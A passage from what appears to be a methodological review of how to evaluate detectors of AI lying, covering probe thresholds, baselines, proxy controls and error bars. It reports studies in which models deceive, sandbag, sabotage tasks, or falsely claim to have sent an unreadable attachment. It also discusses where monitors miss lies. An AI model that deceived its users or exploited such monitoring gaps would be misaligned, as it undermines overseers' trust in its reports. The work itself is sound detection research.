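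Unequal spread in the scores can change recall greatly even when the AUROC stays the same. At an AUROC of 0.90, recall at 1% false positives is 30% if the scores of lies and honest answers vary equally. It rises to 61% if the scores of lies vary twice as much as those of honest answers, because more lies then have very high scores, and falls to 4% if they vary half as much.

### Where the conversions hold and where they fail

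Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe to separate true from false denials of a hidden goal, and its results fit the formulas well. Its true positive rate of 94% and false positive rate of 3% give a d′ of 3.44 and a predicted AUROC of 0.992, and the reported AUROC is 0.995.

They also work fairly well for weak detectors. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five deception probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The training examples were true facts, cut off before the end, that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probes found a direction in the activations using either logistic regression or the difference between the average activations under the two instructions. They used the last token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over all tokens, or learned how much weight to give each one.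 On new facts in the same format, three of the five probes had a perfect AUROC.

Bajwa and Poesio then tested the probes on 796 examples, half of which contained unfamiliar deception. Most of the examples were role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. The last column of the table gives the recall that the formula predicts from each AUROC.

| Probe | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives, reported | Recall at 1%, predicted |
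|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average | 0.722 | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 0.685 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Difference of averages, average | 0.679 | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 2.3% | 1.9% |

The best probe caught about 30 of the 398 lies. Bajwa and Poesio lead with AUROC because different kinds of probe have scores on different scales, and because they think the ranking is what matters in monitoring. The first reason is sound, but the second needs qualifying because someone who can check only a small share of answers uses only the top of the ranking. At this threshold, the probe misses more than nine in ten lies, even though an AUROC of 0.72 suggests a moderately useful detector.

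The same study also includes a case where the formula clearly fails. Bajwa and Poesio trained other probes to detect sycophancy in replies to a supposed professor who states a belief about, for example, which country a city is in. They tested these probes on 1,000 replies about arithmetic, where the professor might claim that 18 − 12 = 5. One probe had an AUROC of 0.879 and a recall of 20% at 1% false positives, not far from the predicted 25%. Another had a similar AUROC of 0.861, but its recall was only 5%, compared with a predicted 21%. The formula can also predict too low a recall. On topics from its training data, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.976 and a recall of 86%, compared with a predicted 68%.

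### AgentDecept

The largest apparent failure comes from AgentDecept, a benchmark in which Zhang and colleagues have AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. It has 477 versions of 257 tasks, each with some pressure on the agent, such as an order from an authority, a corrupted file or a limit on how often it can look things up. In one task, agents had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user, while another made a text file with the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each agent's reports with a record of what it had seen and done. Among runs with a clear verdict, the language model found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's and 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

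Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to detect the deceptive runs. They had no access to Gemini's activations, so they fed transcripts of its runs to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations. The probes therefore measure how GLM-4.7-Flash processes a transcript of the lie. Each probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the run's score is the highest of these.

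The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with such claims and 295 without. The table compares the probe's recall with the formula's predictions.

| False positive rate | Recall, reported | Recall, predicted from AUROC 0.979 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37 runs) | 71% |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 79% |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 89% |

But the figures are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues count recall per run but false positives per "neutral turn". A turn is one step in a run, and runs average 16 turns. They don't say whether the AUROC compares runs or turns, although the counts of 37 and 295 suggest runs. They also don't say whether the neutral turns come from the 295 runs without false claims or from other material.

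If each neutral turn independently has a 1% chance of a false flag, an honest run of 16 turns has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. At the same threshold, the probe misses 81% of the lying runs. If we pair every lying run with every honest run, the honest run would therefore score higher in at least 0.81 × 0.15, or 12%, of the pairs. With an AUROC of 0.979 over runs, this could happen in at most 2.1% of pairs. So either the false flags are concentrated in a few runs, the neutral turns come from different material, or the AUROC doesn't compare runs.

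We therefore can't use the gap between 71% and 18.9% to measure how badly the formula fails. The steep rise in recall is some evidence that the scores are not normally distributed with equal spread. A detector that followed the formula and caught 18.9% of lies at 1% false positives would catch about 42% at 5%, but this one caught them all. A few neutral turns with very high scores would produce that pattern if the lying runs all scored within a narrow range just below them. However, with 37 lying runs, the exact shape is uncertain.

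Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that a high AUROC does not guarantee high recall when few false alarms are acceptable. Results from the sycophancy probes, with both measures calculated on the same replies, support this. Someone who wants to use the AgentDecept probe would learn most from its recall when it flags 1% of honest runs, because a single false flag is enough to send a whole run for review.

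## Setting the threshold and reporting how it was set

To interpret the claim that a detector catches 80% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, a reader needs to know which honest answers the 1% refers to and what counts as one answer. Both choices can change the reported recall by 20 percentage points or more.

### The procedure in order

Researchers first choose a calibration set, a collection of answers they presume to be honest. Cooney and colleagues use a model's answers to Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. Such answers are easy to collect, but a few lies among them can make a strict threshold too high. If 1% of the answers are lies and they get the highest scores, a threshold that flags 1% of the set flags only those lies. It then misses other lies that a threshold set on honest answers alone would catch.

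The calibration answers should also resemble the honest answers the detector will score in use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how much this matters for jailbreak detectors, which flag prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With thresholds set on other real users' prompts, it flagged between 3.2% and 5.4%. The new thresholds were higher, so the detector also caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, the false positive rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and the average share of attacks detected fell from 97% to 57%. One likely reason the first thresholds were too low is that the detector's reference examples included prompts from the curated collection,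 so other prompts from that collection got unusually low scores. Calibration answers should therefore come from a different source than the training data.

The next choice is the unit, which can be a token, an answer or a whole conversation, depending on what someone will act on. If a reviewer reads the whole conversation whenever the detector flags any part of it, the unit is the conversation. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false positive rate per step becomes 40.1% over ten steps if the steps are independent. If they aren't, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. More data on single steps can't narrow this range, so researchers have to score whole runs.

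Most probes score every token, so researchers need a rule for combining these scores into one per unit. Cooney and colleagues averaged the scores over the answer's tokens, excluding any written reasoning, while Zhang and colleagues took the highest token score in the run. Averaging can hide a short lie in a long answer. The maximum tends to rise with length, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a high-scoring token, so a threshold set on short chat answers may flag too many long ones.

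Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes, varying which tokens they averaged, among other things. The choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 0.3% on Llama 3.3 70B, while the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions used in training explained about 71% on both. But AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks answers, so a choice that hardly affects it may still affect which answers the probe flags.

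With one score per unit, a threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 honest answers goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Ties can make it impossible to hit the target exactly. If a judge gives 4% of honest answers a grade of 8 or more and 0.5% a grade of 9 or more, no threshold flags exactly 1%. Very small calibration sets can't support a strict threshold. In one of four test settings, Gao had only 23 independent calibration cases and set no threshold.

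Researchers then freeze the threshold before looking at the test results. Gao fixes the unit, the probe's layer and the rule for combining scores in advance, and does not split versions of the same task between the calibration and test sets. The detector runs on the test set once, and failed runs stay in the record.

The last step is to measure the false positive rate again, on honest answers from the test setting. In another of Gao's settings, an AI agent read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, and probes predicted whether it would carry them out. Each case consisted of ten attempts. Gao aimed for a 10% false alarm rate and set the threshold using the highest-scoring safe attempt in each of 100 calibration cases. On the test set, the main probe raised a false alarm in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. Gao estimates that 14 or more false alarms would have about a 0.2% chance of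 occurring if the test cases were like the calibration cases, so the two sets probably differed.

### A replication that changed a headline result

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe but could reproduce that performance only by setting the threshold as the released code did, which appeared to differ from the method described in the paper. The described method averages the token scores in each answer, then sets the threshold to flag 1% of answers. According to Cooney and colleagues, the code instead pooled the tokens from all calibration answers and took the 99th percentile of their scores. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%, as mentioned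 earlier.

Average scores usually vary less than single-token scores, because high and low scores within an answer partly cancel. If the token scores were independent, the average of four would have half the standard deviation of one. The table shows two invented calibration sets of four honest answers each. The target is to flag a quarter of the answers.

| Set | Answer | Token scores | Average |
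|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 |
| Equal lengths | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 2 |
| Equal lengths | 3 | 2, 2, 4, 8 | 4 |
| Equal lengths | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 7 | 2 |
| Unequal lengths | 5 | 6, 8 | 7 |
| Unequal lengths | 6 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Unequal lengths | 7 | 3, then nine scores of 1 | 1.2 |
| Unequal lengths | 8 | 3, then nine scores of 1 | 1.2 |

In the set with equal lengths, a threshold of 4.5 flags a quarter of the tokens (those scoring 5, 6, 7 and 8), but no answer has an average that high. A threshold of 3.5 flags one answer in four, as intended. Pooling the tokens therefore makes the threshold too high. Lowering it to 3.5 raises both the false positive rate and recall. For example, the detector now catches a lie with an average score of 4, which it missed before.

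In the set with unequal lengths, the two long answers supply 20 of the 24 tokens, and nearly all of these have low scores. A threshold of 2 flags a quarter of the tokens but half of the answers, because both short answers have averages well above 2. The threshold that flags a quarter of the answers is 6. Pooling makes the threshold too low here, and raising it to 6 lowers both rates because the detector now misses the lie with an average of 4.

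The reported result matches the second case. On the same scores, recall can fall only if the threshold rises, so the released threshold was too low and probably flagged more than 1% of honest answers. This is an inference, because Cooney and colleagues don't report either threshold or its false positive rate. They also don't explain why the released threshold was too low. The smaller variation of averages would usually make it too high, but unequal answer lengths could make it too low. If the inference is right, 96% is the probe's recall at an unknown false positive rate above 1%, and 73.2% is the better estimate of its recall at 1%.

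According to Cooney and colleagues, the original study warns that thresholds are unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, can greatly alter recall. Tehabsim and colleagues saw an extreme case with one kind of jailbreak on Llama 2, where the share of attacks detected rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. This can happen when many scores are bunched just below the threshold.

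### Good ranking, poor decisions

A correctly calculated threshold can still lead to poor decisions. Cooney and colleagues' version of the linear probe uses a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca answers. On trained lies, it had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means the share of lies it flagged was only four percentage points higher than the share of honest answers.

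Part of the explanation may be that the threshold was set using ordinary chat. Suppose the threshold is 5. If honest answers to questions about a secret average 1 and lies average 2, the probe flags almost nothing. If the averages are 8 and 9, it flags almost everything. The probe ranks lies above honest answers equally well in both cases, but its balanced accuracy is close to 50%. The false positive rate on the honest test answers would show which has happened.

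The 1% target may explain even more of the gap. The table applies the bell-curve formulas from the previous section to a detector with an AUROC of 0.75.

| Honest test answers flagged | Lies flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.54 |
| 5% | 24% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.64 |
| 32% (best threshold) | 68% | 0.68 |

Even if the threshold had carried over and flagged exactly 1% of the honest test answers, balanced accuracy would have been only about 0.54.

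Cooney and colleagues also built a probe that reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "Did you lie in the last message?" On trained lies, it had the same median AUROC as the first probe, 0.75, but a higher median balanced accuracy, 0.65. Its threshold was also meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, with the follow-up question added. Under the formulas, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 must flag at least about 13% of the honest test answers to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The second probe may therefore have done better partly because its threshold missed the 1% target by more than the first probe's did. This is uncertain because the scores may not follow bell curves and the medians combine different models.

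Tehabsim and colleagues call it an operating-point failure when a detector ranks cases well but its threshold is in the wrong place for the cases it is supposed to catch. In a ranking failure, the scores don't separate the two groups, so no threshold can help. One of Gao's agent probes probably had an operating-point failure. Its AUROC was 0.92 on single attempts, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. It also raised no false alarms, which suggests that the threshold was too high for the test cases. At the threshold meant for 10%, it caught four of the 38, still without a false alarm.

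### What the choice of threshold does to a comparison

The simplest way to set a threshold is by rule of thumb. Cooney and colleagues use a threshold of 8 for their judge, which matches its prompt's description of grades of 8 to 10 as "definitely lying" and 6 to 7 as "quite likely lying". *Beyond Liars' Bench* uses 0.5, the default for classifiers that output a probability. A rule of thumb needs no calibration data, and if researchers choose it in advance, they can't fit it to the test set. But they won't know its false positive rate until they measure it.

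Comparing a judge whose threshold was set by a rule of thumb with a probe whose threshold was set to a strict target can therefore be misleading, because balanced accuracy penalises the probe for having to meet a low false positive rate that the judge didn't have to meet. The difference in thresholds doesn't explain all of the judge's advantage in Cooney and colleagues' study, though. The judge also ranked answers better when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide its belief about the user's gender, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.68 for the linear probe.

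Setting every threshold on the same ordinary chat gives all the detectors the same target false positive rate and uses no test answers. But the comparison is fair only if the thresholds carry over equally well to the test set. If one detector flags 0.5% of the honest test answers and another flags 15%, the second will probably catch more lies even if it is no better at ranking lies above honest answers. A report of recall from such a comparison should therefore include each detector's measured false positive rate.

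Researchers can also pick the threshold that gives the best result on the test set. This inflates the score because the chosen threshold also fits the chance features of that set. If a detector outputs random numbers for 50 lies and 50 honest answers, the best threshold chosen afterwards gives a balanced accuracy of about 56% on average. With 500 of each, it gives about 52%. Comparing a tuned detector with one whose threshold was set in advance causes a larger distortion. By the formulas, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 could score about 0.68 with a tuned threshold, compared with the 0.52 that Cooney and colleagues report with a threshold from ordinary chat.

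The same problem arises when researchers use the test set to choose the probe. Natarajan and colleagues chose one probe using 150 answers they had set aside, and it had an average AUROC of 0.721 over ten datasets. When they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the average was 0.797. They present the higher figure as a ceiling, and some of the gain may be real, since different probes may suit different kinds of deception. But a reader who compared 0.797 with another study's result for a probe chosen in advance would overrate Natarajan and colleagues' probes.

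Tuning the threshold on the test set is defensible if researchers do it for every detector, the set is large and they label the results as the best achievable. To get a threshold suited to the test setting and an unbiased score, they can choose the threshold on some of the answers from that setting and test on the rest. They need only honest answers to set the threshold for a target false positive rate, but they also need lies to set one that maximises balanced accuracy.

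## Choosing baselines and controls

Researchers compare a detector with baselines, which are simpler methods scored on the same answers. An AUROC of 0.80 is well above chance, but it is no improvement if asking the same model whether it lied also gives 0.80. Researchers also need controls, which are versions of the test that show whether the detector responds to lying or to something that accompanies lying in the test set.

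### Baselines from guessing to a human reader

The table orders the usual baselines by how much they demand.

| Baseline | What it requires | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | The scores carry some information |
| Always answering "honest" | Nothing | Plain accuracy doesn't just reflect how rare lies are |
| A rule on length, style or word counts | Labelled examples | The detector uses more than surface features of the text |
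| A prompted judge the size of the subject model | A good prompt | Training or access to activations added something |
| A stronger prompted judge | A larger model and more computing | A more capable reader can't simply replace the detector |
| A human reader | Hours of work | The detector could take over some human review |

When a study reports plain accuracy, an important baseline is a rule that always answers "honest." In the test settings of Hopkins and colleagues, Qwen3-235B lied 20.1% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 41.7%, so this rule would be right 79.9% of the time on Qwen3-235B and 58.3% on GPT-OSS-120B. A detector with 80% accuracy would therefore barely beat the rule on Qwen3-235B but would beat it by almost 22 percentage points on GPT-OSS-120B.

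A rule that doesn't use the content of the answers can also score well on balanced accuracy. In the same study, every model lied more than 76% of the time on tasks that gave it a reason to underperform, and less than about 32% of the time on sycophancy tasks. If a test set had equal numbers of answers from each kind of task, with lie rates of exactly 76% and 32%, a rule that flagged every answer from the underperformance tasks would catch 70% of the lies and flag 26% of the honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 72%. To remove this advantage, researchers have to balance lies and honest answers within each kind of task, not just overall.

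The standard surface baseline is a logistic regression on word frequencies, with more weight given to words that are rare in the rest of the collection. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy for Gemma 3 12B. Probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline scored 0.88 and 0.84, and probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. The Gemma probes may therefore rely largely on wording. But probes could score at most 0.03 above a baseline of 0.97, so the factual test set could hardly have shown a large advantage even if they had one.

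In other tests, word counts are nearly useless. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes probes that read a model's activations to predict where in its written reasoning it commits to deceiving. The activations carried a useful signal, but word-frequency baselines stayed near chance, even one that used all the reasoning up to that point.

A surface baseline is a fair comparison only if it gets the same text and as much training data as the probe. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model's decision to intervene or hold back, probes were only slightly better than a word-frequency baseline before the model reasoned and much better afterwards. But the baseline saw only the prompt, so the second comparison doesn't test whether the words of the reasoning would have done as well as the activations. Less training data can also weaken a baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-frequency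 baseline for detecting toxic language had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples, but 0.836 with 500.

The next baseline is a prompted judge. Wang and colleagues asked each subject model to classify its own statements, quoted back to it as a transcript, and got an average AUROC of 0.82 over five settings. Their best method, which first trained the model on unrelated examples of honesty, reached 0.88. A method that changed the model's activations to make it more honest before it judged scored 0.54, and they dropped probes after poor early results in two settings. The prompt takes little effort to write, yet it did better than some more elaborate methods.

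The accuracy of such judges varies a lot, though. In the Aletheia's Quest contest, EleutherAI lists an average AUROC of 0.513 for the organisers' self-evaluation baseline and 0.758 for their small separate judge. Wording also matters, as Wang and colleagues found that quoting the transcript generally worked better than asking the model a follow-up question. If researchers try dozens of probes but only one prompt, some of the probes' advantage may come from the extra effort.

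Probes can also beat a stronger judge, though this is harder. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model, on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than the monitor did. The methods were closer in AUROC, and the probes won on two of the three largest models. The 1% comparison uses the best of several kinds of probe for each agent, which somewhat favours the probes. On Kimi K3, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 depending on the kind of probe. That choice alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 25 points.

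A human reader is the most expensive baseline, and not always the strongest. People do little better than chance at judging whether other people are lying, but a reader with time to check facts could do much better on a model's false claims. In a fair comparison, the reader would see the same transcript as the detector but not the labels.

### Gain over a text-only method

Researchers should report how much a detector that reads activations (a white-box method) improves on the best method that reads only text (a black-box method). Some researchers call this improvement the black-to-white gain. Activations encode the text the model has processed, so a probe can score well by detecting cues that are visible in the text. In that case, an auditor gains nothing from access to the model's internals, which many auditors don't have.

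The gain over a text-only method depends heavily on how good that method is. EleutherAI's white-box detector had an average AUROC of 0.945 on the contest's validation sets. The table compares it with four text-only alternatives.

| Text-only method | AUROC | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Organisers' self-evaluation | 0.513 | 0.432 |
| Organisers' judge | 0.758 | 0.187 |
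| EleutherAI's own black-box detector | 0.926 | 0.019 |

The gain over the organisers' judge is about ten times the gain over EleutherAI's text-only (black-box) detector. Most of the difference comes from better use of the judge. In EleutherAI's text-only detector, the judge first answers the user's question without seeing the subject model's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of plain claims and decides twice whether the reply is deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped the second time.

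A gain of 0.019 is small but not negligible, because it cuts the share of pairs in which an honest answer outranks a lie by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%. The gain varied between test sets, from a loss of 0.018 on one model's transcripts to a gain of 0.060 on another's. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap, with about 0.97 for its white-box detector and 0.95 for its black-box one.

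Not all of EleutherAI's gain comes from activations. The white-box detector also uses the probabilities that the subject model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether its reply was accurate and honest. It uses a probe only when the transcript includes tool use and the judge finds no factual claim to check. Measuring the probe's contribution would require testing the detector without it.

A probe can also improve detection without beating the judge. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that many combinations of a probe and a text-based method did better than either alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The study looked at high-stakes conversations rather than lies, but the same comparison would suit lie detectors. The gain from adding the probe is the combination's score minus the text-based method's score.

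A probe's gain over a text-only method also depends on which text that method is given. On the trained models of Cooney and colleagues, the judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 and the best probe 0.65, so the gain was −0.17. But the judge was given the model's private reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies that showed up there. The hidden-goal denials of Hollinsworth and colleagues looked alike without the reasoning, so almost everything their probe achieved on them was a gain over text. A study should therefore state whether its text-only method was given the reasoning, and ideally report results with and without it.

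### Training on some kinds of lie and testing on others

The experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, shows how much the assessment of a detector depends on the baseline and the test set. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to make models lie. In one setting, a chess program learns that it will be shut down if its rating gets too high, then picks a poor move and defends it. In another setting, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right option. The star then appears next to a wrong option, and the model chooses that option and invents a justification that does not mention the star.

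The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and indicate with a single letter whether it contained a lie. They chose Gemma because prompting alone left room for improvement, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the prompt. They trained the models on half the kinds of lie, using about 5,000 examples per group, and tested them on the other half. Lies made up 50% of the data.

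Fine-tuning raised the detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, and longer training didn't close the gap. The fine-tuned detector barely beat the same model prompted without fine-tuning on these new kinds. A study that tested only on familiar kinds and compared the result with guessing would have made the detector look very successful.

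Detectors carried over between similar tasks. Training them on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle ASCII material helped them detect deliberately bad chess, which also involves a claimed lack of ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and training on other kinds of lie hardly helped with deliberate underperformance. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and it didn't extend to new kinds of lie, which fits the researchers' view that the detectors learned surface features of each setting.

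Another explanation is that the subject model has no access to what the detector is supposed to report. In the star setting, the star may determine the answer while the model builds its justification from the question alone. The model would then have no information about the star's effect to report, and training it to answer "Did you lie?" couldn't supply that information. This could also partly explain why judges that read the transcript as outsiders did better than models asked about themselves.

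With simple prompting, the much larger Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that larger prompted models often beat fine-tuned detectors. However, Qwen appears to have judged its own lies rather than Gemma's, so both the judge and the test material changed. Qwen's lies may have been easier to spot, and having Qwen judge the Gemma transcripts could test this. Either way, anyone planning to fine-tune a small detector should first measure how well a large prompted model does on the same answers.

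The fine-tuned detector could still be useful to a developer who expects the same few kinds of lie to recur and has labelled examples of them. For that developer, 0.95 is the relevant figure. An auditor looking for new kinds of lie should expect something closer to 0.70.

### The identical-reply test

When lies and honest answers differ in some other way, a detector can score well by using that difference as a proxy for lying. To control for this, researchers can remove or reverse the difference and check whether the detector still scores well.

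EleutherAI built a control for false denials of knowledge. They asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They then paired every question with the same reply: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the others. Because its wording never changes, a detector can't use the wording to tell the false replies from the true ones.

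Three judges from different model families still had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. To find out how, EleutherAI removed the reply and asked one judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, whether it knew the answer to the question. Its response predicted the label about as well as the judges had. Whether it could give the correct answer predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When the researchers compared only questions the judge got right with each other, and likewise those it got wrong, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from chance.

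The judge can stand in for the subject model because the two know much the same things. Only about 23% of the questions were unknown overall, but when one of the two didn't know an answer, the other didn't either about 96% of the time. The judges did no better than chance on denials about the model itself, where general knowledge doesn't help.

The test shows that a judge can get a moderately good score on false denials without finding any sign of lying in the reply. It doesn't show that judges score longer answers this way, since those may contain real clues. It also doesn't measure how a probe would do on denials the subject model produces itself, because the researchers wrote the reply.

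How much it matters that a detector relies on a proxy depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can be useful even if it picks up something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

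Shared knowledge is a good proxy for the weak hope. If nearly every model of similar size knows the capital of France, a subject model that claims not to know it is probably lying, and an auditor would be right to investigate. The proxy fails if a developer has removed the knowledge from the subject model, because its denial is then true. It also fails if the subject model knows things the judge doesn't, which becomes more likely as the subject model gets more capable.

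### The model-identity control

A proxy can also be useless in practice. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They used probes on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content and style of a text. The probes caught 89% of the deceptive answers when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

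Lin and colleagues then applied the method to honest answers from two different models. It distinguished the two sets with high accuracy, although neither contained deception, because the probes had learned to recognise which model wrote a text. If most of the deceptive examples in a dataset come from one model and most of the honest ones from another, a detector can score highly just by recognising the model.

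The fall from 89% to 2% under the same-model control shows that the method depended on differences between models. The honest-versus-honest test shows that those differences are large enough to explain a high score. Sandbagging could still leave a trace in text that these probes didn't detect.

The argument that a proxy may be good enough fails here, because someone monitoring a deployed model already knows which model it is, and the model's identity is the same whether it lies or not. At most, the proxy could help trace unlabelled text to a model already known to sandbag, which is a different task.

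Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with judges that monitor another model's answers. The judges tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66. A wrong answer is weak evidence of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), because models also give wrong answers when they find the questions hard. To control for this, researchers can compare deliberate mistakes with honest ones, so that every answer in the test is wrong.

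Another approach is to look for evidence that incompetence would not produce. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes asking the same question in several wordings. A model that lacks an ability should fail in a consistent way, while one that feigns incompetence has to fake each failure separately, and the failures may not match. Lin and colleagues report that a method of this kind caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate. Guessing would catch 5% at the same rate.

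### Instructions, fine-tuning and the answer a model is supposed to give

Many deceptive examples come from models told to deceive, so a probe may learn to recognise the effects of the instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for probes on two Llama models, using a test set that combined instructed and spontaneous lies. When the researchers split the set, the probes separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected the spontaneous lies.

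Models might lie spontaneously only in certain scenarios, and those scenarios could have unusual scores for other reasons. To hold the scenario fixed, the researchers also calculated how often a deceptive answer scored higher than a truthful answer to the same example. The result was much the same. Some of the spontaneous lies may have been milder or mislabelled. In one case, the supposedly deceptive answer disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and their scores differed by less than 0.01. Whatever the reason, the combined figure is weak evidence of how well the detector catches spontaneous lies.

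A related control can show whether fine-tuning makes a lie hard to detect. Cooney and colleagues had used system prompts to build fine-tuned models with a secret about the user's gender, and they gave the same prompts to ordinary models. Their "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted models, so its poorer results on trained lies are probably due to the fine-tuning. The ordinary linear probe and the method based on unrelated questions were near chance even on the prompted models, so the type of secret was a problem for them without any fine-tuning.

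Sometimes a probe's training data can't distinguish between two explanations of what the probe detects. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Researchers often train probes only on situations where the model is expected to be truthful, which in this game means conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true number always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could be tracking either.

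A version of Gemma 2 9B always lied to rivals. A probe trained only on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at detecting the true number in conversations with rivals. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.994 at detecting the expected answer, because the expected answer in those conversations is always the opposite of the truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals detected the true number perfectly in the same test conversations. The first probe's low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

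The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two explanations may not account for the whole improvement. Because the prompt states the number, the probe may also be reading a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief. Still, the result shows that an AUROC far below 0.5 is not evidence that the model has lost the information. EleutherAI found that every linear probe it rechecked after the contest fell below chance on at least one dataset. Such a probe may still carry information about lying, but an auditor would have to know in advance when to reverse its scores to use it.

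## Stating the uncertainty of an accuracy figure

A detector that beats its baseline by 0.02 on one test set could lose to it on another set of the same kind, because each set contains only some of the questions that researchers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection. The score on a test set is then an estimate of the score on the whole collection, and its standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one draw to the next. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated to contain the whole collection's score in about 95% of draws. For large test sets, it is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

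### An interval for each measure

True and false positive rates are proportions, so the exact binomial interval suits them. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 1,000 honest answers. The lower end of the interval is the true rate at which 10 or more false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 10 or fewer would. This gives about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the true rate could be nearly double the observed 1%. A simpler method uses the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of answers. It gives 0.4% to 1.6% here, but it fails when there are no false alarms, because the standard error is then zero. The exact interval for no false alarms in 100 honest answers goes up to 3.6%.

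A test set with fewer than 100 honest answers can't measure a 1% false positive rate, because a single false alarm puts the observed rate above 1%. Bajwa and Poesio give no recall at 1% false positives for test sets that small. Showing that the true rate is below 1% takes more data. A detector would have to classify about 370 honest answers without a false alarm before the upper end of the confidence interval fell below 1%.

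The same method works for recall at a fixed threshold. The AgentDecept probe that detected 7 of 37 lying runs at its strictest threshold has a recall interval of 8% to 35%.

Balanced accuracy combines two rates, so its standard error combines theirs. With *n*₁ lies, *n*₀ honest answers, true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*,

standard error = ½ √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*₁ + *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀).

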